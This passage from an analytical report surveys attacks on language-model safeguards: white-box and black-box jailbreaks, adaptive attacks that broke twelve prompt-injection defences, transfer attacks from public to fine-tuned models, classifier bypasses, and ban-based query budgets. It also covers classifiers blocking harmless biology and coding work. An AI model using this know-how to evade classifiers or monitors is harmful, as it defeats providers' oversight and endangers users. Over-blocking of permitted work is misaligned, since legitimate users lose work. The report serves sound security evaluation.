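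The white-box average was clearly higher than the black-box average for two models, slightly higher for another two, and 13 points lower for Qwen3-8B. Seeing the weights can't make an attacker weaker, because someone who has them can still run every black-box attack, so the Qwen3-8B result must reflect the particular attacks tested. A fairer measure of what the weights add is how much the best attack improves when the attacker can choose from all 20 attacks instead of only the 16 that don't need the weights. By that measure, the weights added 8 to 11 points on three models, one point on Phi-4-instruct and nothing on Qwen3-8B.

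The averages depend heavily on which attacks are included, because there were only four white-box attacks and their success rates varied widely. Across the five models, the rates were 72.2%, 60.9%, 27.8% and, for GCG, 8.2%. Their average was 42.3%, compared with 36.8% for the black-box attacks. Leaving out the most successful white-box attack would lower the white-box average to 32.3%, and leaving out GCG would raise it to 53.6%.

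GCG's poor result probably owes a lot to its small budget. Hong and colleagues gave it 500 steps but a batch size of one. If batch size has its usual meaning for this attack, GCG tested one candidate at each step instead of 512, or about 0.2% of the number in its original budget. Its result is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can do with gradients. GPTFUZZER, a black-box attack capped at ten queries, succeeded on 84.6% of requests. It recorded an average of 1.9 queries per request, though the logged counts aren't strictly comparable between attacks.

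The models' own limitations also affect the comparison. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when they were plainly worded, but to an average of only 24.8% after a black-box attack had rewritten them. Small models often can't follow a disguised request, so a clumsy disguise can leave the attacker worse off. (The first column is so high partly because Hong and colleagues chose half the requests for being ones that many models answer without any attack.)

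An attack can turn a safe reply into a harmful one, or a harmful reply into a harmless one, typically by confusing the model. In their data, white-box attacks made safe replies harmful on 22.5% of requests, and black-box attacks did so on 21.2%. White-box attacks made harmful replies harmless on 16.1% of requests, compared with 20.3% for black-box attacks. So about 4.2 points of the 5.5-point advantage for white-box attacks came from spoiling fewer answers that the attacker would have got without an attack, and only 1.3 points came from overcoming more refusals.

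This evidence suggests that gradients give attackers a modest advantage, at least against small models. Consistent with this, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that ready-made templates needed far less computation than their gradient attack. But an attacker who has the weights can also test any number of prompts without the provider knowing, and a comparison that fixes each attack's budget in advance leaves out most of that advantage.

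### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Papers that propose a defence often report attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that use attacks older than the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 such defences, choosing for each the method they expected to work best and adapting the attack to that defence.

Their gradient attack was GCG. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, receives a score, tries again for up to five rounds, and is trained on the results of many sessions. The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model improve the promising ones, using up to 800 queries. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The table lists the most revealing signal that each automated attack received from the target.

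| Type of defence | Defence | Signal from the target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Text of replies | 95% or more |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | Gradients | 96% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | Token probabilities | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers | Token probabilities | 100% |
| Extra training | StruQ | Token probabilities | Every case tested |
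| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | Text of replies | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Replies and detector's score | 90% or more |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Replies and detector's score | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Token probabilities | Every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | Text of replies | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Each defence was tested on roughly the same benchmark that its own paper used, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. The figures also depend on the model behind the defence. Several of the search results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those rates too, but did not test this.

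Gradients contributed to only one of these results, and on that defence an attack without them did slightly better. Token probabilities guided the attacks on four defences. Providers of hosted models often don't reveal these probabilities, so an ordinary customer could not have run those attacks in the same form. Searches that needed no access to the weights defeated the remaining eight defences, though four of these searches received the detector's confidence score, which a provider could easily withhold.

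These results do not show how much access the attacks needed, because Nasr and colleagues mostly did not test whether the attacks would still work with less information. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so it made sense to give the attacker every advantage.

The value of knowing the defence is easier to assess, because MELON was tested against attacks made with and without that knowledge. MELON protects AI agents against prompt injection by running the agent twice, once on the user's real task and once on a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action was probably prompted by something it read and not by the user, so MELON raises an alarm. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, repeated attempts to find a working attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge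 of MELON, and in 95% with the paper and the details of the implementation. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that an informed attacker could carry out.

Data Sentinel depends on a secret that is more like a cryptographic key. A detector has to repeat a hidden string after reading the suspect text, and failure suggests that the text has taken control of it. The string is easy to change, as Kerckhoffs thought a key should be. But keeping it secret did not stop an injected text that misdirected the main model and left the detector able to repeat the string, because the defence tests only whether the text has taken control of the detector.

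The participants in the contest did not know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text. Both the people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because the search had one run at each scenario and they had up to several hundred. Of the individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and two did worse than the search.

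An attacker who plants text for a stranger's agent to read usually can't see that agent's reasoning, so the contest gave attackers more information than they would have in a real attack. But an attacker can often open an account with the same service and test attacks on their own agent, so hiding one user's session from outsiders doesn't remove this feedback entirely.

### Attacks developed on another model

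Attackers who lack a model's weights may have those of a closely related one. Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's internal workings only slightly, so a weakness in the public version may remain in the private one.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often it does. They took eight public models with safety training and made five fine-tuned versions of each, for tasks such as programming and mathematics. Their attacker has the public model's weights but can't query the private, fine-tuned version before the attack. The table averages the results over the eight families, using 100 harmful requests.

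| What the attacker could see | Attack | Range across families | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the private model | GCG | 29.6–70.2% | 50% |
| Weights of the public model only | GCG | 9.4–39.6% | 22% |
| Weights of the public model only | Attack designed for transfer | 62.6–89.0% | 76% |
| Neither | Multilingual attack | 11.0–25.4% | 17% |

GCG succeeded less than half as often without access to the private model's weights. But the attack designed for transfer did better without those weights than GCG did with them. To develop it, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the public model and recorded which jailbreaks still worked on them. They could predict this from patterns of activity inside the public model, with about 75% accuracy in one model family, even for a fine-tuned version they had held back. They then searched for prompts that produced the patterns that predicted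 success. All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, so the provider sees nothing until the attacker submits a finished prompt.

The private models did not have to be exact descendants for this to work. Prompts developed on one family often succeeded more than 60% of the time on another, although they usually worked better within their own family. Training on human preferences after the fine-tuning lowered success by 5 to 13 points. Nearly all these models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest had 13 billion. Many small businesses run models of this kind, but the results provide little evidence about the largest closed models, whose ancestors are not public.

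Transfer to those models seems harder and less predictable. Prompts that Ehghaghi and colleagues carried from a small open-weight model to a larger one succeeded on only 15% of requests. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) had more success with attacks they developed on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which reason about safety before they answer. Two of their four methods won't run against a closed model, because one needs gradients and the other needs special tokens that providers reserve for themselves. The other two worked on all three closed models they tried. On a scale where 0 is a refusal or a harmless answer and 100 is an extremely specific and harmful one, scores ranged from 42 for GPT-5.4-nano to 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. The same two methods scored between 53 and 73 on the gpt-oss models, which were also reached through an API and given the same requests.

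Closed access ruled out two of the four methods. It can't fully explain why the other two scored lower on the closed models, which also differ from gpt-oss in size and training. The method that needed gradients succeeded on 67% to 75% of requests to the smaller gpt-oss model, depending on the benchmark, while the most successful method exceeded 90%.

Feedback from the target still helps an attacker who has a substitute to practise on. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked their own classifier-protected system. They succeeded 71% of the time when they could see which component had blocked a request, but 33% of the time when they had developed the attack entirely on a substitute.

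Tan and colleagues propose a way for companies to make their private models less like the public models they are built from. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders and rescales parts of the public model's weights without changing its answers, so fine-tuning starts from a different internal arrangement. In the four model families where they tested this, their attack's success rate fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. The method can be public because the secret is the set of random numbers that determines the rearrangement, and a company can draw new ones for every model.

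The size of that effect is a little puzzling. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same answers as the public one, so any prompt that breaks one must break the other, and the protection can only arise during fine-tuning. Reordering alone shouldn't produce it, because standard training methods treat a network's units the same whatever their order. Presumably the rescaling changes how fine-tuning updates the weights. If so, an attacker without the company's secret might still recover some of the lost success by randomly rescaling their own practice copies before fine-tuning them.

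### Does a system prompt need to be secret?

System prompts are hard to hide from users, and the extraction results that NIST cites suggest that a provider should expect some users to read its prompt. The effect on safety depends on how much protection the prompt gave.

Safety instructions in the prompt gave little protection in most tests. When Tan and colleagues added a safety reminder to the prompts of their private models, the success of their transfer attack fell by between 2 and 5 percentage points. Another method of adding safety instructions lowered it by between 2 and 4. The instructions were completely secret in this test, because the attacker had built the attack on the public model and never received a reply from the private one. Since they achieved so little even then, keeping them secret can't have been worth much.

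Safety instructions can also make attacks more likely to succeed. RPO, one of the 12 defences in the table above, uses a model's gradients to find the wording of a safety prompt. When Hong and colleagues added it to their five open-weight models, average attack success rose by 3.2 points according to their main automated judge, though a second judge found no clear effect. But the effect varied by attack, as RPO cut the success of two attacks by 36 points each and raised that of four others by 15 to 26 points. An attacker who discovered that a service used this prompt would know which attacks to prefer, so disclosing its use could do some harm.

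The other two prompt defences in the table are meant for agents. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On three of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested, the search attack succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios, with or without either defence. They conclude that such defences add no robustness. The results for GPT-5 Mini fit that conclusion less well. The attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The 28-point drop with Spotlighting, over 80 scenarios, is probably not due to chance, although they note that the search's results vary a great deal between runs.

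Any protection Spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini probably did not depend on secrecy, because the model receives the same instruction whether or not the attacker has read it. Contest participants who knew nothing about these two defences still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. None of these experiments tested the effect of secrecy directly by giving one group of attackers the system prompt, withholding it from another and comparing their success rates. Until someone runs that test, a sensible provider will write the system prompt as though customers can read it, and will keep passwords and other secrets elsewhere.

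### Secrecy as delay

A secret design can waste an attacker's time, even though Kerckhoffs's principle warns against depending on one. The contest gives some idea of how much, because in one scenario participants attacked the same agents with and without MELON, unaware that it existed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it, so the average number of submissions per success rose from about nine to about 250. If submissions were independent, an attacker limited to 20 would have had roughly a 90% chance of at least one success without MELON and an 8% chance with it.

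These figures measure the effect of a defence that attackers don't know about. Part of that effect would remain if they did know, but the contest had no informed group to show how much. The benefit also varied between models. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it (2.4% compared with 1.9%). Still, a difference like the one on Gemini would matter to a provider that can notice repeated failed attacks and respond to them, because there would be far more of them to notice.

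Secrecy may delay attackers only once. When Nasr and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning attacker against Data Sentinel, its scores were uniformly low until it found a few attempts that partly worked, and then it improved very quickly. Most of the effort went into finding the first weakness. Whoever finds it can share the result with others, who then start where the first attacker finished. Secrets that differ between targets protect better, because learning one reveals nothing about the next. The random rearrangement of weights creates a different secret for each target, but an undisclosed detector design is a shared secret if every customer's system uses the same one.

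Automated attackers also shorten the delay that secrecy provides. In the search attacks on agents, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence, counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded. Sending a hundred queries takes far less than a year, so a company that keeps its design secret for a year may not be protected for that long.

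Secrecy also has a drawback for the defender, because it keeps out people who might find and report a weakness. Most of the 12 defences looked nearly perfect until someone other than their designers attacked them with enough effort. Nasr and colleagues urge AI companies to tell their human testers about every defence in the system, and urge academic researchers to publish their code. A company can follow the first recommendation without making the design public if its hired testers sign a confidentiality agreement. It then learns how the defence performs against informed attackers and still benefits from whatever delay secrecy provides.

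## How much protection do the provider's safety classifiers add?

Keeping a model's design secret only delays attackers, but a safety classifier can block a harmful answer even after the model has produced it. The attacker then needs a prompt that gets the model to help without the classifier flagging either the prompt or the reply. Classifiers protect a model only while its provider runs them, so their protection is a large part of what a provider gives up by publishing the weights.

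### How classifiers surround a model

An output classifier often checks a reply while the model is still writing it, so the provider can cut the reply off partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained input and output classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content on a subject is forbidden and which is allowed. A language model used the rules to write many examples of forbidden and allowed requests and replies, and reworked some of them to resemble known jailbreaks. The classifiers learned from these examples. To change what they block, the company can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

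Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes newer classifiers that work in two stages. A small detector called a probe examines the main model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation. To train its classifiers for hacking, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

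Using two stages saves a good deal of computation. The original classifiers processed everything and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A probe adds very little because it uses calculations the main model has already done. If the second stage needs half as much computation per request as the main model but runs on only 2% of requests, it adds 1% on average. This is about the figure Anthropic gave for a two-stage system in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026).

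### 3,700 hours and one universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues tested the same model with and without classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with classifiers for about a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

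The 3,700 hours are the combined time of all participants, including the 335 who didn't finish. The average was 11 hours per person, so the winner may have needed a few days. The result is encouraging for a provider worried about many amateurs, but less so for one worried about a single expert, particularly if the expert publishes the method.

Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing on the two-stage system found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The testers and rules differed between the two tests, so the results don't establish how much harder the newer system is to break. The improvement in false refusals is clearer. The 2025 classifiers blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and the newer system blocked 0.05%.

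### Why classifiers cover only a few subjects

Even those small percentages are a problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks serious help with a weapon. A classifier that catches it will also block 380 harmless requests at the older false refusal rate, or 50 at the newer one. A provider running 20 such classifiers, each for a different kind of harm, would block between 1% and 7.6% of harmless requests if no two classifiers blocked the same one. Blocking that many may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but few customers would accept it to prevent minor harms such as rude jokes.

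Classifiers block more useful work in subjects where it looks like dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about isolating toxins would block that research too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked, because it didn't yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous questions from harmless ones more precisely. In August it rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted from the model by about 85% in its tests. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their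 work.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only something harmless. The margin improves security but causes more false refusals, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

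Anthropic reduces the inconvenience of blocking by sending most blocked requests to an older model instead of refusing them. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the company meant to block, so it isn't a false refusal rate, but it is far above 0.05%.

### The same model with and without safeguards

Prompt injection offers the most direct comparisons, because Anthropic publishes results for the same model and number of attempts with its safeguards on and off. These safeguards are mainly probes that check what an agent has just read for hidden instructions, and some products add a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Both differ from the classifiers that look for misuse.

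When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. If this test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later ones did, attackers succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

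The table gives results from the June 2026 system card and from Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In every row the model could reason at length before acting. The reduction is the share of successful attempts that disappeared when Anthropic turned the safeguards on.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts: without, with | Reduction | Scenarios broken: without, with |
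|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 28% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 70% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5%, 0.5% | 98% | 81, 5 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 200 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 9% | 8, 11 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, browser | 10 | 29.7%, 6.5% | 78% | 71, 25 of 129 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93%, 18.21% | 80% | 40, 40 of 40 |
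| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 19.47%, 15.76% | 19% | 36, 35 of 40 |

VentureBeat describes the 7.03% attack success rate against Opus 4.8 as a rate for single attempts. More exactly, it is the average over 8,000 attempts, 200 in each of 40 scenarios. An attacker who kept trying in the same scenario did much better, and eventually succeeded in more than half of the scenarios.

The results for Opus 5 show how much the number of attempts matters. Its safeguards stopped 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, yet the attacker still broke every scenario. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p without safeguards, and the safeguards independently stop a fraction f of successes. The probability falls to (1 − f)p, so the attacker needs about 1/(1 − f) times as many attempts. If f is 80%, the attacker needs about five times as many, so 200 attempts with safeguards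 are equivalent to about 40 without them. When more than 90% of attempts succeed without safeguards, 40 attempts are more than enough to break a scenario.

By the same calculation, the browser safeguards on Opus 4.8 multiplied the number of attempts an attacker needs by 63. That would be strong protection against an attacker with ten tries, but very little against one with several thousand. The formula underestimates the protection if the safeguards detect a particular attack every time, since repeating it would then be useless, and overestimates it if the attacker learns from being blocked.

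### Why the reduction varies so much

The reduction ranges from 9% to 98%, partly because few attacks on some models succeed even without safeguards. On coding tasks, only 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in three more scenarios, but in each, one attempt in 200 succeeded instead of none, and Anthropic found the difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few successes, we can't tell from the test whether the safeguards would help against a better attack.

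A more important limitation is that the attacks were not developed against the safeguards being tested. After attacks on Mythos 5 had a 6.5% success rate in the browser test, Anthropic built updated safeguards that brought the rate down to 0% in the same 129 scenarios. A company that develops a defence after studying a set of attacks should expect it to do well against that set. In the September version of the test, testers reused attacks developed on an older model, Opus 4.7, against newer models. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on, but an attacker who could practise against those safeguards would be a harder test.

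Meta publishes separate safeguards that developers can run alongside its open-weight models. According to VentureBeat, these safeguards cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public set of 97 agent tasks. One of them is a detector called PromptGuard 2. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for a PromptGuard detector, the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. The versions and tasks may have differed, but the gap is large enough that a reduction measured on known attacks should count as an upper estimate of the protection a safeguard adds.

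VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% browser figure for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, and that developers who connect to the model directly don't get the safeguards in those products. For these developers, the relevant figure is closer to 31.5% unless they build their own protections.

### When one classifier undermines another protection

Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but was far easier to hijack in the coding test. In June, prompt injections succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5. In September, in what appears to be the same test, they succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5 without safeguards against prompt injection. The injected instructions looked like hacking, so Fable 5's hacking classifier sent 99% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to prompt injection. The classifier is meant to stop malicious users,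 but it made this attack on honest users about 20 times as likely to succeed.

Fable 5.1 had the same weakness. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and Anthropic traced every success to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, but that doesn't prove it is immune, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most dangerous. Probes for prompt injection lowered the overall success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

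Diverting requests to older models has a similar side effect on misuse. In Anthropic's general audit, Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse with its classifiers on than with them off, because the older models sometimes answered requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. The older models are less capable, so their answers may be less dangerous. Refusing outright would avoid both problems, but it would be worse for the many users whom the classifier stops by mistake.

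### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a natural experiment

Anthropic released the two versions on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra classifiers to screen content. Mythos 5 had no classifiers for hacking, so Anthropic protected it by giving access only to vetted organisations that defend important software.

When tested on writing working attacks on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials. Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place when the classifier triggers, succeeded in 8.8%. On another hacking test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests, so the results show how much capability an ordinary user would lose, but not how much a determined attacker could recover.

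Anthropic estimated the second with an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, which had lighter safeguards. This comparison doesn't isolate the classifiers' effect, because the three models differ in other ways, but running the same attacker on Mythos 5 would have.

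People also attacked Opus 4.8, behind nearly the same classifiers, in a public contest run with Gray Swan. They made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Two succeeded, both on simpler tasks, and neither was a universal jailbreak. However, contestants couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. A paying customer can do both, so the low success rate is partly due to the contest's restrictions.

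The UK AI Security Institute had fewer restrictions and made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for a whole task. These results were interim, and the institute warned against using the time taken as a measure of Fable 5's relative strength. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

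### The disputed jailbreak

Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It added that nearly all language models have a long-standing weakness to being coaxed past their own refusals, and that its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model.

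The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Pliny got Fable 5 to answer questions it was trained to refuse, that was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic concedes in its reply that this is possible and bases its argument on the classifiers. Its claim that the answers gave no meaningful help is harder for outsiders to check, because the company itself examined the evidence and decided what counted as meaningful.

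Researchers at Amazon separately found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

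In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. It argued that if every company had to recall products over such jailbreaks, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the bypass more seriously, noting that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version and that its restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

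In its fuller defence, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the researchers had bypassed the classifier but had only obtained output within its safety margin. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

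Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* rely heavily on Anthropic's account. The government's reasons for restricting Anthropic are known mainly through Anthropic itself, as is the verdict of US government testers that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's claim about the weaker models is more credible than a general assurance because it is specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to test. But the claim doesn't rule out that the same technique could have led to something worse.

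Much of the dispute was about what the classifiers should block. By September, Anthropic had decided to let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic has also proposed a severity scale that rates a jailbreak as merely informational if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. A serious jailbreak can therefore become trivial by the next year as other models catch up.

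Because Anthropic hosts the classifier, it was able to retrain it in under three weeks and apply the change to every user at once.

### Five hours or ten minutes

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Xander Davies said that companies protect the same model better against some kinds of harm than others. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm.

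Davies attributes the gap to companies' deliberate investment in a few subjects, which includes additional safety training as well as classifiers, so the extra hours can't all be credited to the classifiers. He also calls the time taken a "pretty rough" measure. The time depends on the skill of his team, who had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies and had broken every one they tried. A beginner might need much longer than five hours, or might copy a published attack.

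The gap explains why people can disagree so sharply about whether a model is safe. A company can truthfully report that experts struggled for hours to get help with a biological weapon while users post the same model's answers to other forbidden requests on the day of release, and neither result reliably predicts the other.

A comparison of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the same unevenness. Anthropic sent both versions plainly worded harmful requests in 16 policy areas, from violence to election fraud, and in seven languages. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time without the classifiers, and Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time with them, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all the measured protection therefore came from the model's own training, which these requests were not designed to get around.

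## What do rate limits, monitoring and account bans add?

When a classifier blocks a request, the user can reword it and try again, but rate limits and prices restrict the number of attempts. Account-level monitoring links requests that might look harmless individually. A ban ends the customer's access, and identity checks make it harder to come back under another name.

Linking requests matters because some harmful projects consist of requests that look ordinary individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to source European-made equipment through China and Hong Kong, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for supplier searches, tender documents and price enquiries. Anthropic says this kind of procurement is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

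A monitor that adds up a classifier's flags across a user's requests can also be more accurate than the classifier alone. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of an honest user's requests and correctly flags half of an attacker's. After 100 requests, the honest user has one flag on average and the attacker has 50, so a threshold of 20 flags separates them almost perfectly. But this assumes that false flags are independent of each other. A classifier that mistakes one of a virologist's questions for an attack will probably mistake the next one too, so false flags accumulate for users whose legitimate work looks most dangerous.

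### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that reach certain risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or hacking may go to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may also act against work with legitimate uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. It can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which gives the company an option short of a ban when it is unsure about someone.

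According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer temporarily loses access to the model when suspicious activity passes a threshold, which the page doesn't give. The customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation.

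Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), compared with 690,000 in the same months a year earlier (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The rise is hard to interpret, partly because the two totals may count different things. The 2026 page lists breaches of the company's terms of service and its rules on supported countries among the grounds for enforcement, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy. One fraudulent network can also account for thousands of bans.

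Anthropic says in its threat report that it tries to trace such networks to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all the accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Most customers therefore never face the check, and attackers can also escape it by avoiding suspicion.

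### How a ban becomes a query budget

Suppose a provider closes an account after F flagged requests, and flags a share f of the attacker's probes. The account then yields, on average,

probes per account = F / f

If a provider bans an account after F = 20 flags, and each probe independently has a probability f = 0.5 of being flagged, the account lasts 40 probes on average. The standard deviation is √(F × (1 − f)) / f, or about six, so roughly two-thirds of such accounts would last between 34 and 46 probes.

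The table applies the formula to different users. The values of f are illustrative, except for 0.05%, which is the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage classifiers blocked ordinary traffic.

| User | Share of requests flagged | Requests before 20 flags | Requests before 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attacker | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| Virologist | 5% | 400 | 100 |
| Careful attacker | 2% | 1,000 | 250 |
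| Ordinary customer | 0.05% | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold shrinks every budget in the same proportion, so the careful attacker still lasts longer than the virologist. Only better evidence can change that, whether from a more accurate classifier, a human reviewer or proof of where the virologist works. The provider could also let flags expire after a week or a month. Ordinary customers would then almost never lose their accounts by accident, but an attacker's budget would renew as old flags expired.

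A budget of 40 attempts is tight only for an attacker who needs to explore. In the earlier worked example, where requests vary in difficulty, an attacker who used all 40 on a single request would succeed about 63% of the time.

### 660,000 queries for $330

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated attacks had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacks ran on accounts exempt from bans and took about 660,000 queries (roughly $330) against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 (roughly $210) against OpenAI's.

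Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, so price did not prevent the attacks. A rate limit would have slowed them, but only a severe one would have stopped them. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account would need almost two years to make 660,000 queries. Many businesses that build on a model, though, need far more than 1,000 queries a day.

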